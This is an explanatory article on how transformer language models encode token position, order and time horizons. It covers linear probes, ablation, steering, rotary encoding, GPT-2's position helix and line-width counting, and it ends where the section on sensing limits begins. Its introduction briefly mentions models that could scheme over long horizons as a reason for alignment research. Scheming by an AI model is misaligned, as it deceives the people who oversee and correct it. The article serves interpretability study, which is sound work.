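# How large language models represent position, order and time, and whether they separate the near from the distant future

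## What position, order and time horizon mean inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. To do this well, it needs information about where each piece is in the text. Much of what people write also concerns time, such as which event came first, what year it is, or how far off a deadline is. Researchers look for information about position and time in the numbers a model computes to predict the next piece. Their findings bear on whether a model has something like a clock with marked steps or only a rough code for earlier and later.

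Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have two reasons to ask whether language models separate the near from the distant future. First, a goal that ends at a certain time may need some internal representation of when that time comes, which also comes up in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about model time. Second, a system that weighs only near consequences poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons, as Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*.

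### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) studies seven fairly small models with 26 to 40 layers and vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.

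Each token keeps its own vector all the way up the stack. The layers read this vector and add to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the rule for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the stream as it enters the layer, and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention (Attn) has added its part.

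Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all shorter than the token's own vector. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted values to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

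Attention heads can use only the current token and earlier ones. The last token's vector is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and many experiments on time measure that vector.

### Five notions that are easy to confuse

In the sentence "Before the museum opens in June 2030, the builders will repair its roof," the word "museum" is in third position. Order is a separate concept and has two senses here, because the sentence mentions the opening first but the repair happens first. Blything and Cain (2016), in *Children's Processing and Comprehension of Complex Sentences Containing Temporal Connectives*, tested 108 children aged three to seven and found that they understood sentences most accurately when the order of the clauses matched the order of the events.

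Suppose a model is writing this sentence and has reached "builders". It may or may not represent the four words still to come. June 2030 is a calendar date, which is the same for every reader at any time. A time horizon is how far into the future an event, a deadline or the consequences of a choice lie, so it depends on when the sentence is read. For a reader in December 2026 the opening is three and a half years away, and for a reader in May 2030 it is next month.

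Position, order and time horizon are all different from the clock time that passes while a model runs. *ChronoState* (2026) stresses that token position does not measure clock time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) gives the example of a user who pastes in a long passage, which adds many tokens in almost no time. A model could roughly estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written, but only if it wrote at a steady speed and had information about that speed.

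The internal code for each of the five notions could take one of two forms. A per-step coordinate distinguishes neighbouring steps equally well over the whole range, so steps 900 and 901 are as easy to separate as steps 2 and 3. A graded code distinguishes earlier from later, or nearer from farther, with varying precision. It might separate 2 from 3 and 90 from 900 easily, but blur 900 and 901. A model could well have a per-step coordinate for one notion and a graded code for another.

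Four tests help to establish how a model represents position, order or time. The resolution test checks whether neighbouring steps can be told apart in the representation. The spacing test checks whether the steps are evenly spaced, logarithmically spaced or only in the right order. The boundary test looks for a sharp change anywhere along the range, such as a line between the near and distant future. The use test checks whether the model's behaviour depends on the representation at all.

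### Reading a quantity from the vectors

The standard instrument is the linear probe. Researchers run many texts through a model, save the vectors from one layer, and label each vector with the true value of the quantity, say the year that the text mentions. They then fit a formula

ŷ = w · h + b

which multiplies every entry of the vector h by a weight and adds up the results. If the formula predicts the labels of fresh texts, the layer contains information about the quantity in an easily accessible form. The weights w also mark out a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe's reading is how far along that direction a given vector lies.

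Where the labels are classes, the score is the share of correct answers. Where they are numbers, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

High probe scores can mislead because a flexible enough formula will find patterns in noise, so researchers keep the probe simple and add controls. In one control, they shuffle the labels, so that any remaining success comes from the probe's flexibility. In another, they replace the learned direction with a random one. Gupta and Shenk trained probes to separate sentences about the short term from sentences about the long term. At the best layer of each model, the probes classified between 98.8% and 99.5% of sentences correctly. Accuracy averaged between 49.4% and 50.5%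 with shuffled labels and between 48.0% and 53.1% with random directions, where guessing would give 50%.

A probe can pass both controls and still only detect the phrase "this afternoon". *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to find out whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, therefore also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. Gupta and Shenk instead wrote a second set of sentences without time words. In one pair, a household is either "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". The probes also succeeded on these sentences but scored best deeper in the network, which is consistent with the model having to infer the time horizon from the activity.

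A failed probe shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover the quantity at that layer and token. The information may still be present at another layer or token, or in another form.

Probes need labels, so they find only what researchers already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's vectors from just a few of them. Many of these directions are features, which means they become active for a recognisable property of the text. Some quantities need more than a single straight direction. As a count or a date increases, the vectors may trace a curve, which researchers call a manifold.

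### Resolution, spacing and boundaries

R² is a poor guide to a probe's resolution. Suppose that positions run from 1 to 1,000 and that a probe typically misses by 30. Its R² is about 0.99 because 30 is small compared with the spread of positions, but the probe cannot reliably tell position 500 from position 501. Testing resolution requires comparing the error with the size of a single step near the start, middle and end of the range.

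The opposite can also happen, with a probe recovering the order of values but not the values themselves. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed them for depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. On strings longer or deeper than those in training, the probe's estimates still rose with the true depth, but R² fell below zero, meaning the estimates were less accurate than guessing the mean depth every time.

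On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two delays depends on their ratio. The step from 1 day to 10 days is as long as the step from 1 year to 10 years, since both multiply the delay by ten. On a linear scale, the second step is 365 times as long as the first.

| Scale | 1 day | 10 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (days) | 1 | 10 | 365 | 3,650 |
| Logarithmic (log₁₀ of days) | 0 | 1 | 2.56 | 3.56 |
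| Rank only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Logarithmic compression reduces resolution for distant times. The gap between day 1 and day 2 is 0.30 on this scale, while the gap between day 365 and day 366 is about 0.0012, some 250 times smaller. If the amount of noise is the same everywhere on the scale, a logarithmic code is graded, meaning that its resolution gets coarser as times get further away.

The idea comes from the study of human perception. In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest increase a person can notice is proportional to the starting intensity. If someone needs 2 extra grams to notice a change in a weight of 100 grams, they need about 20 at 1,000 grams. Gustav Fechner treated each just-noticeable step as one unit of sensation. Each unit then requires an increase ΔI proportional to the intensity I, so sensation grows with log I, a relation known as the Weber–Fechner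 law. Young children and people with little schooling also tend to space numbers logarithmically on a line, and *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar compression of numbers inside language models.

A logarithmic code is hard to distinguish from one that records only order. Gupta and Shenk used ten delays, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", and fitted a straight line between the logarithm of the delay and the reading along the probe's direction. The average R² exceeded 0.90 in all seven models. But the ten delays are almost evenly spaced in logarithms, so a line based on rank alone predicts nearly the same readings. The logarithmic line fitted better in 97.4% of the fits, but its average margin in each model was between 2.6 and 4.8 points on the Akaike criterion, which balances fit against the number of free parameters. Gupta and Shenk themselves treat anything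 up to 6 points as inconclusive. Delays spaced unevenly in logarithms would make a sharper test.

A probe trained only on the labels "short" and "long" cannot reveal a boundary between the near and distant future, because it will cut any smooth scale in two. A line at 170 centimetres likewise divides a crowd into short and tall people without showing that there are two kinds of people. Finding a boundary requires testing the delays in between. A real boundary would appear as a jump in the probe's reading between two neighbouring delays, with much smaller changes on either side. A bend is weaker evidence, since a scale that flattens out for very distant dates may have reached the end of its range.

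### From presence to use

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information, but later layers may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models incidentally encode properties of language that their task does not require, and that a probe could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene in the model and observe how its output changes.

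One way is ablation, the removal of a component or a direction. To remove a probe's direction w, they subtract from each vector the part that lies along it:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

Sharma and colleagues did this in their bracket models, which have to close the most recently opened bracket first. The researchers could read off depth, the distance between brackets, and the position of the bracket due to be closed. Removing the depth directions did not hurt the models' performance on the harder tasks, and removing a few distance directions barely hurt it. But blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

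The depth and distance information is readable, but it is not entirely idle. When the researchers intervened on the head's queries and keys instead, they found that this information helps direct the head's attention. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an unchanged output after ablation does not prove that a model ignores the ablated information, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way.

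Activation patching swaps information inside a model instead of deleting it, as ablation does. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, for example a plan for this week and the same plan for the next decade. They copy internal vectors from the first run into the second and measure how far the second output moves towards the first. A narrower version copies only a vector's component along one direction, which tests whether that direction alone carries the effect. Patching results can contradict probing results. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from some vectors in the last layer, although patching them changed nothing. In middle layers, patching flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

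Steering, finally, adds a vector to the residual stream while a model is running:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector v often comes from a probe, or from the difference between the average vectors of two sets of texts, and α sets the strength of the push. If pushing along a "long-term" direction makes a model choose long-term options, the direction has some causal influence. The model may not ordinarily use that direction to choose, however, since the same push can disturb several features at once. The layer where probes work best is also not always the layer where steering works best. In the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined, probes for temporal preference, meaning how the timing of an option's benefits affects the weight it gets, did best at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At high steering strength, the model's writing began to deteriorate.

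## How a model tells where a token stands in the text

Position is the simplest of the five notions, but attention alone does not supply it. A head's match score depends only on a query and a key, and without added position information these would be the same wherever their tokens stood. Luo and Love point out in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (2025) that a transformer without this information would process "The cat sat on the mat" and a scrambled version of it identically.

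A model can get information about a token's position from three sources. Designers can add a position vector to each token's vector, or rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The third source is the causal mask, which limits each attention head to the current token and earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which researchers still use heavily because it is small and open, uses added vectors and the mask. Most current open models use rotations and the mask.

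### Position vectors

The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token. For position t, the entries come in pairs:

sin(ω_i t), cos(ω_i t), where ω_i = 1 / 10000^(2i/d)

Here i numbers the pairs and d is the length of the vector. Each pair behaves like the hand of a clock that turns by ω_i radians per token. Fast hands separate neighbouring positions, and slow hands separate the beginning of a long text from its end. Multiplying the pairs for positions m and n entry by entry and adding the results gives

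sin(ωm) sin(ωn) + cos(ωm) cos(ωn) = cos(ω(m − n))

so the similarity of two position vectors depends only on how far apart the positions are.

GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of computing them from a formula. It stores 1,024 vectors in a table, each with 768 numbers in the smallest version, and training adjusts them like any other weights. The table sets a hard limit on the length of the text because it has no vector for a 1,025th position. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, found that learned vectors encode absolute position in models that write from left to right, and mainly local position in models that fill in gaps and can use the text on both sides.

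Once a position vector is part of the token's vector, it also enters the match score. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write out the score in the first layer. With e for a token's own vector, p for its position vector and W for the combined query and key weights, it is

(e_m + p_m)ᵀ W (e_n + p_n) = e_mᵀWe_n + e_mᵀWp_n + p_mᵀWe_n + p_mᵀWp_n

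The first term compares the two tokens, the last compares their positions, and the middle two compare a token with a position. A head can therefore select tokens by content, position or both.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. It adds nothing to the residual stream.

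Take one pair. Let the query's arrow have length |q| and angle α, and let the key's arrow have length |k| and angle β. If the pair turns by θ radians per token, a query at position m ends up at angle α + mθ and a key at position n at angle β + nθ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

score = |q| |k| cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = |q| |k| cos((α − β) + (m − n)θ)

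The score depends on the positions only through their difference, m − n, so positions 7 and 5 give the same score as positions 1,007 and 1,005. The full match score is the sum of the scores from many such pairs, each with its own speed θ, so for given arrows it too depends only on the difference.

In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The next table shows the cosine for the fastest pair and for a slow pair that turns by 0.01 radian per token, when both arrows start at the same angle.

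| Distance in tokens | Fast pair (1 radian) | Slow pair (0.01 radian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.9996 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 44 | 0.9998 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 |

The fast pair drops by almost half from one token to the next, but it repeats about every 6.3 tokens, so at a distance of 44 it is almost back to its starting value. The slow pair repeats only about every 628 tokens, so it easily separates a distance of 44 from 0 but barely separates 1 from 0. A head that combines several speeds can identify a distance that no single pair can.

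Finding the previous token takes one small adjustment. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) give every query the same arrow and turn that arrow forward by one step to make every key. The score is then |q|² cos((m − n − 1)θ), which peaks when the key is exactly one token back. With |q|² = 10 and the fast pair alone, the previous token scores 10 and its two neighbours score 5.4. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so the previous token gets about 100 times the weight of either neighbour. Lengthening the arrows sharpens the peak without limit.

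Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has heads that closely resemble this construction. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each arrow, which limits how much a pair can contribute to the score, across ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. The fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stood out for using them, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token. A third kind of head, which uses both fast and slow pairs, attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker that opens the text.

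The slow pairs change so little over short distances that a model can use them to match meaning almost regardless of position. Over long distances, even these pairs rotate enough to disrupt the matching. With the standard setting, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over the 128,000 tokens Llama 3 can take in, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that this is why Meta slowed the rotation in that model. They also trained models of 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44, while removing rotation from every pair raised it to 4.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

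The inventors of RoPE justified it partly by saying that it makes attention fade with distance, and Luo and Love still describe it as a built-in preference for nearby words. Barbero and colleagues proved that this fading is not inevitable. For any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention score peak at that distance, and with random queries and keys the average score does not fall with distance. How distance affects a model's attention therefore depends on training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) examines the training data, as well as the encoding and the mask, as a source of a model's positional behaviour.

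Heads with a fixed offset are also common in models other than Gemma. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, ran 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each through Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For offsets below five, they found heads in all three models that give, on average, at least a tenth of their attention to the token that many places back. When they replaced the texts with random tokens, most of these heads still gave that token more than half as much attention as before, so the pattern hardly depends on what the text is about.

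This happens because, in these heads, the queries or the keys are nearly the same for every token before rotation, although the tokens' own vectors differ widely. The score is then close to a sum of cosines of the distance, and the fast and medium pairs contribute most to its peak. When Cheng and colleagues lowered their threshold, they also found heads that favour a token more than 1,000 places back, but that token received only about a thousandth of the attention on average. Rotary models thus pick out the nearest few tokens much more strongly than any distant one.

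### What the causal mask reveals

A model can infer a token's position even without position vectors or rotations. Suppose an attention head gives equal attention to the current token and all earlier ones. At position t there are t such tokens, so each gets a share of 1/t. If the head's value is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, its output is 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this construction to prove that the first layer of a model without position encodings can recover absolute positions.

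The gap between the signal's values at neighbouring positions t and t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)), or roughly 1/t², so it shrinks quickly further into the text. At positions 10 and 11, the values are 0.1000 and 0.0909, a gap of about 0.009. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, they are 0.001000 and 0.000999, a gap of about 0.000001, which is 9,100 times smaller. On a logarithmic scale the gap would shrink only like 1/t, so this signal loses resolution faster than a logarithmic one. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) makes the same point in terms of weights, which must grow rapidly with t for a model to separate neighbouring positions far into a text.

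Models can work with only this kind of signal. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 13.10 with no encoding, 13.05 with learned vectors, 12.93 with fixed sinusoids, and 12.51 with ALiBi, which lowers each match score in proportion to distance. Models can do without an encoding because of the mask. When they trained a gap-filling model, which has no mask, perplexity was 147 without an encoding and about 4 with any of the three.

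They also trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to read each token's position from the model without encodings. It did no better than chance at the first layer but became useful within four layers. By the middle of the model, it was about as accurate as the same kind of probe on the model with learned vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text and less precise further on, as expected from the 1/t argument.

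Some of the position information that a probe can read is a by-product of the architecture. According to *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), a probe can read position even from an untrained transformer that receives random vectors, and reads it better when there are more layers. The average of many random vectors is smaller than the average of a few, because their differences cancel out. The size of an attention head's output therefore depends on how many tokens it has averaged, even if the network never uses this information.

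To test whether the model uses position information, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before a chosen token. The model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it depends on absolute positions, because shuffling changes both which words are neighbours and how far each word is from the start.

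Other evidence suggests that relative distance matters more. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models trained with different encodings. The model without encodings had patterns most similar to those of a model with the relative encoding of T5, an older Google model, and least similar to those of models with absolute vectors or rotations. T5's encoding is less precise at longer distances. It has a separate learned adjustment for each distance up to 15 tokens, groups longer distances into bands that widen on a logarithmic scale, and treats all distances beyond 128 tokens alike.

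The mask also has limits. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on sequences with the useful information at either the beginning or the end. Models with sinusoids or rotations learned to favour either end, but a model with only the mask learned to favour only the beginning. If the mask supplied a full set of position vectors, that model should have been able to learn both. The 1/t proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

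A single head without position encodings cannot reliably pick out the previous token either. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a token repeated several times in a row. Its copies all have the same key in the first layer, so the head must attend to them equally. Several heads working in sequence can do better, and GPT-2 is the best-studied case.

### The helix and the previous token in GPT-2

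GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors form a helix. In GPT-2 small, three dimensions out of 768 capture about 90% of the variation among the vectors, and within those dimensions the positions wind round like a spring from first to last. Among nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers, the helix is clear in all but OpenAI's largest, where it is faint. In the OpenAI models, the earliest positions stray from the curve and are more widely spaced than the rest.

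On a helix, the same turn and shift takes each position to the next, so an attention head could use a single operation to step back one token anywhere in the text. A straight line would also allow this, and nobody has fully explained why training produces a helix.

Gibson also reports in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025) that after about the first hundred positions, the position vectors vary only moderately in length and are almost perpendicular to the token vectors. Before attention, GPT-2 adds each token's vector to its position vector and rescales the sum to a standard length. Because of these two properties, the rescaling shrinks a word's vector by about the same amount wherever the word appears. The amount would vary more if the position vectors differed greatly in length.

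GPT-2 hardly needs a separate vector for each position, even though looking up the neighbouring vector would be a natural way to find the previous token. Replacing each run of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring position vectors with their average leaves its output almost unchanged, and performance begins to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. One test prompt requires the model to copy a phrase in which the order of "apple" and "orange" determines the next word. After the averaging, GPT-2 small still gives the right word a probability above 99%, although "apple" and "orange" may now have the same position vector.

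So the exact order must come from another source, which is again the causal mask. Some heads in the earliest layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all earlier tokens, much like the head in the 1/t construction, and their output to the residual stream varies with position. Feeding GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector isolates the part that depends on position, which forms a second helix. It lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the first but has a different shape, and later heads use this second helix.

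Nearly half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 69 of them, give more attention on average to the previous token than to a token at any other fixed offset. Most do so only loosely. A typical early example is L2H2, meaning head 11's much messier counterpart: head 2 in layer 2, with both counts starting at zero. It finds the previous token in three steps:

1. Its match scores rise with position, so among nearby tokens the later ones score higher.
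2. The mask removes every token after the current one, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
3. The head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token comes out on top.

Suppose the current token is at position 8, and the tokens at positions 6 to 9 score 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mask removes position 9, and the penalty for matching the current token cuts the score at position 8 from 8 to, say, 4. The highest remaining score is then the 7 at position 7, the previous token. The head tends to miss the previous token when it is the same word as the current one, because both then incur the penalty.

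Heads of this kind are imprecise. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together, while L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) gives it about a hundred times as much. L4H11 directly raises the score of the previous token, whereas the earlier heads lower the score of the current one. It can do this because at least six earlier heads have already written information about the previous token to the residual stream, and L4H11 combines their imprecise signals into a precise one.

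Two interventions support this account. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, but doing so just before L4H11 does little harm because the earlier heads have already run. Cutting every fifth token's attention to the previous token in layers 0 to 3 also changes L4H11's pattern, even though the original position vectors are intact.

GPT-2 also uses the result to copy phrases. Copying depends on induction heads, which find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In one copying prompt, the model gives "turtle" a probability of 99%. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that a different word appears to follow the cue, and doubling the head's output, changes the prediction to "pirate" at 65% and lowers "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction changes little, probably because later heads also use the output of earlier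 previous-token heads directly.

### How much of a vector is position

Studying position in a real text requires separating it from content. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by taking averages. They run thousands of texts through a model and split the vector for position t in text c into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

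The first part, μ, is the average of all vectors. The second is what vectors at position t have in common across texts, the third is what vectors in text c have in common across positions, and the last is the remainder.

In GPT-2, the position part follows a smooth spiral through nearly every layer and occupies around 11 dimensions. It is almost perpendicular to the context part, so a head can read one with little interference from the other. Song and Zhong split the match scores into position and context parts too. In their examples, position drives attention to neighbouring tokens, while heads that copy earlier text match the tokens themselves. GPT-2's spiral persists on computer code, which differs from its training text, and a similar curve in the model BLOOM persists even on random tokens.

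The position part differs greatly in size between models. Song and Zhong measured its size relative to the whole vectors on texts from the web, and the next table gives their averages over layers.

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size of position part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 0.84 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 |

Llama 2's figure was even lower on Wikipedia text, at 0.07. This makes sense, since neither ALiBi nor RoPE adds position information to the residual stream. But the position encoding may not account for the whole gap, because the models also differ in training data and size. The Llama 2 in this comparison has 7 billion parameters, and the GPT-2 has 124 million.

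Training data can also change the shape. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers, and its position part was jagged instead of smooth. The model got more than 99% of its sums right at the lengths it had seen, but on average less than 20% with numbers of fewer than five digits. Luo and Love compared learned vectors across families of models. The similarity between GPT-2's vectors rises and falls regularly with distance, as one would expect from a helix. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has the same pattern, but the smallest and the larger OPT models do not. In Galactica, a family that Meta trained on scientific papers, similarity rises and falls in the smaller models but mostly just declines in the largest. Models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained on Python code have different patterns. Training with learned vectors therefore often produces a helix, but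 not always.

### Absolute position in rotary models

In practice, rotary scores depend partly on the tokens' absolute positions, not just the distance between them. If they depended only on distance, a head could not tell a token at position 50 from the same token at position 100, apart from its relations to other tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the effect of absolute position in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on 256-token Wikipedia passages. They first predicted each match score from distance alone, fitting a separate value for each distance. They then added the two absolute positions to the formula and recorded how much R² improved.

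The improvement averaged only 0.014 to 0.018 across heads, although it reached 0.24 in one Mistral head. The improvement was concentrated at the start of the text. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.30 for the first five tokens, 0.03 for positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200.

One cause is the mask. If the score depends only on distance, through some function f, the weight that position i gives to position j (counting from zero) is

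exp(f(i − j)) / (exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i)))

The numerator depends only on the distance, but the denominator gains a term with each additional token. When f is the same for all distances, every weight is 1/(i + 1), which is the 1/t signal again. When nearby tokens get more weight, the signal disappears sooner. If each step back halves a token's contribution, the denominator is 1.875 times its first term at position 3 and 1.999 times at position 10, after which it hardly changes.

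The other cause is the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is. In Llama and Mistral, the first token is always the same opening marker, and its vector is about 14 times as long as a typical vector in the middle of a text. Many heads give this token a large share of their attention, so it provides a fixed reference point. Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask to isolate the residual stream's part of the leak. They then replaced the opening marker's initial vector, which reduced that part by 40% for the first five tokens.

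How much each cause contributes to the leak is uncertain, and Ruscio and colleagues treat the split as approximate. The networks were trained with a mask, and removing it changes all their later vectors. Also, the match scores are computed before the division by the denominator, so the denominator can affect them only through the output of earlier layers.

The researchers looked for a single place where the model stores position and did not find one. Removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the leak in a small Llama model by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, less than the 17% from switching off 52 random heads. This counts against one dominant position feature in the residual stream, but it does not rule out position neurons, which are single MLP units that become active over a certain stretch of the text, because the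 researchers did not test neurons one at a time. They also did not trace the leak to the model's output, so it is still unknown whether these models use absolute position for anything.

Current models can therefore single out the previous token, as GPT-2 can, but they do it differently. GPT-2 builds up a sharp signal over several layers from the mask and a helix. A rotary model can do this with one head in its first layer. That head's queries or keys hardly vary, so repeated words should not disrupt it. The helix remains only as a much weaker curve in the residual stream of current models.

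Both kinds of model locate the immediately neighbouring token precisely. In a rotary head, the match score for "one token back" is the same at position 10 as at position 1,000, as a per-step coordinate requires, but this holds only for short distances. The code for absolute position is graded. It is fairly clear over the first few dozen tokens and then blurs, and GPT-2 still performs well when twenty neighbouring positions share a vector. A model would need a separate code to keep an exact count over a longer stretch, such as the characters in a line, or to track the order of items in a list.

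## How a model counts and senses an approaching limit

To continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, source code or court rulings, a model has to count characters. It must predict a newline, the token that ends a line, whenever the next word would run past the limit. But the input doesn't give the number of characters in each token or mark the margin. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this task. This is the best-understood case of a language model tracking its distance from a limit ahead.

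The researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at limits from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku isn't given the limit as a number and has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability at every limit.

### One line in numbers

One pair of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues has a limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines are 49 and 47 characters long, and the unfinished third line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". In the second prompt the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin" instead of "aluminum".

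| | "tin" | "aluminum" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word with its space | 4 | 9 |
| Length of the line if the word goes in | 46 | 51 |
| Correct next token | the word | a newline |

The model therefore needs the current count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of a word it has not yet written. The text does not determine the width exactly. The first line has 49 characters and the next word, "the", did not fit, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely Haiku narrows such ranges.

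### The count as a curve

The researchers started from a dictionary of ten million features, learned with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features in the early layers track the character count within a line. Each is active over one range, for example from about 35 to 55 characters or from about 45 to 65, and for most counts, two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features represent position more precisely near the start of a line than near its end. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the widening is a property of the model rather than of one dictionary. Place cells in mammal brains divide up space in a similar way, each firing in one area.

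Averaging the residual stream over all tokens with the same count gives one vector for each count from 1 to 150. These vectors lie along a smooth curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variation. In the first three dimensions the curve looks like a helix, as GPT-2's position vectors do. The ten features lie at intervals along the curve, and mixing two or three neighbouring ones reproduces it closely.

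A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. Another probe, trained to choose among the 150 possible counts, had a root-mean-square error of about 5 characters. The two results are consistent because an error of 5 is small compared with the spread of counts from 1 to 150.

Neighbouring counts are still hard to tell apart. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 characters, a reading would assign a token to the correct one of two neighbouring counts only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two counts 20 characters apart, it would be right about 98% of the time. The code is therefore graded, although it sharpens somewhat over the next few layers.

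Its spacing is between even and compressed. A curve built from sines and cosines, which spaces the counts evenly, explains at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible curve with the same number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the widening.

### How attention heads build the count

Each token's initial vector encodes the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer then combine these lengths, using the last newline as a starting point. Each of these heads attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens.

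The head roughly estimates the character count by assuming an average token length of about 4 characters. For example, a head might stay on the newline for 4 tokens and then be able to reach back over another 8. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the count towards 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of reach, it pushes the count towards (4 + 8) × 4 = 48. It also adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

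One head like this gives a crude signal that varies along a nearly straight line. The outputs of heads with different ranges add up to a curve. The five main heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer repeats the calculation with the first layer's estimate as an extra input.

### Sensing the limit

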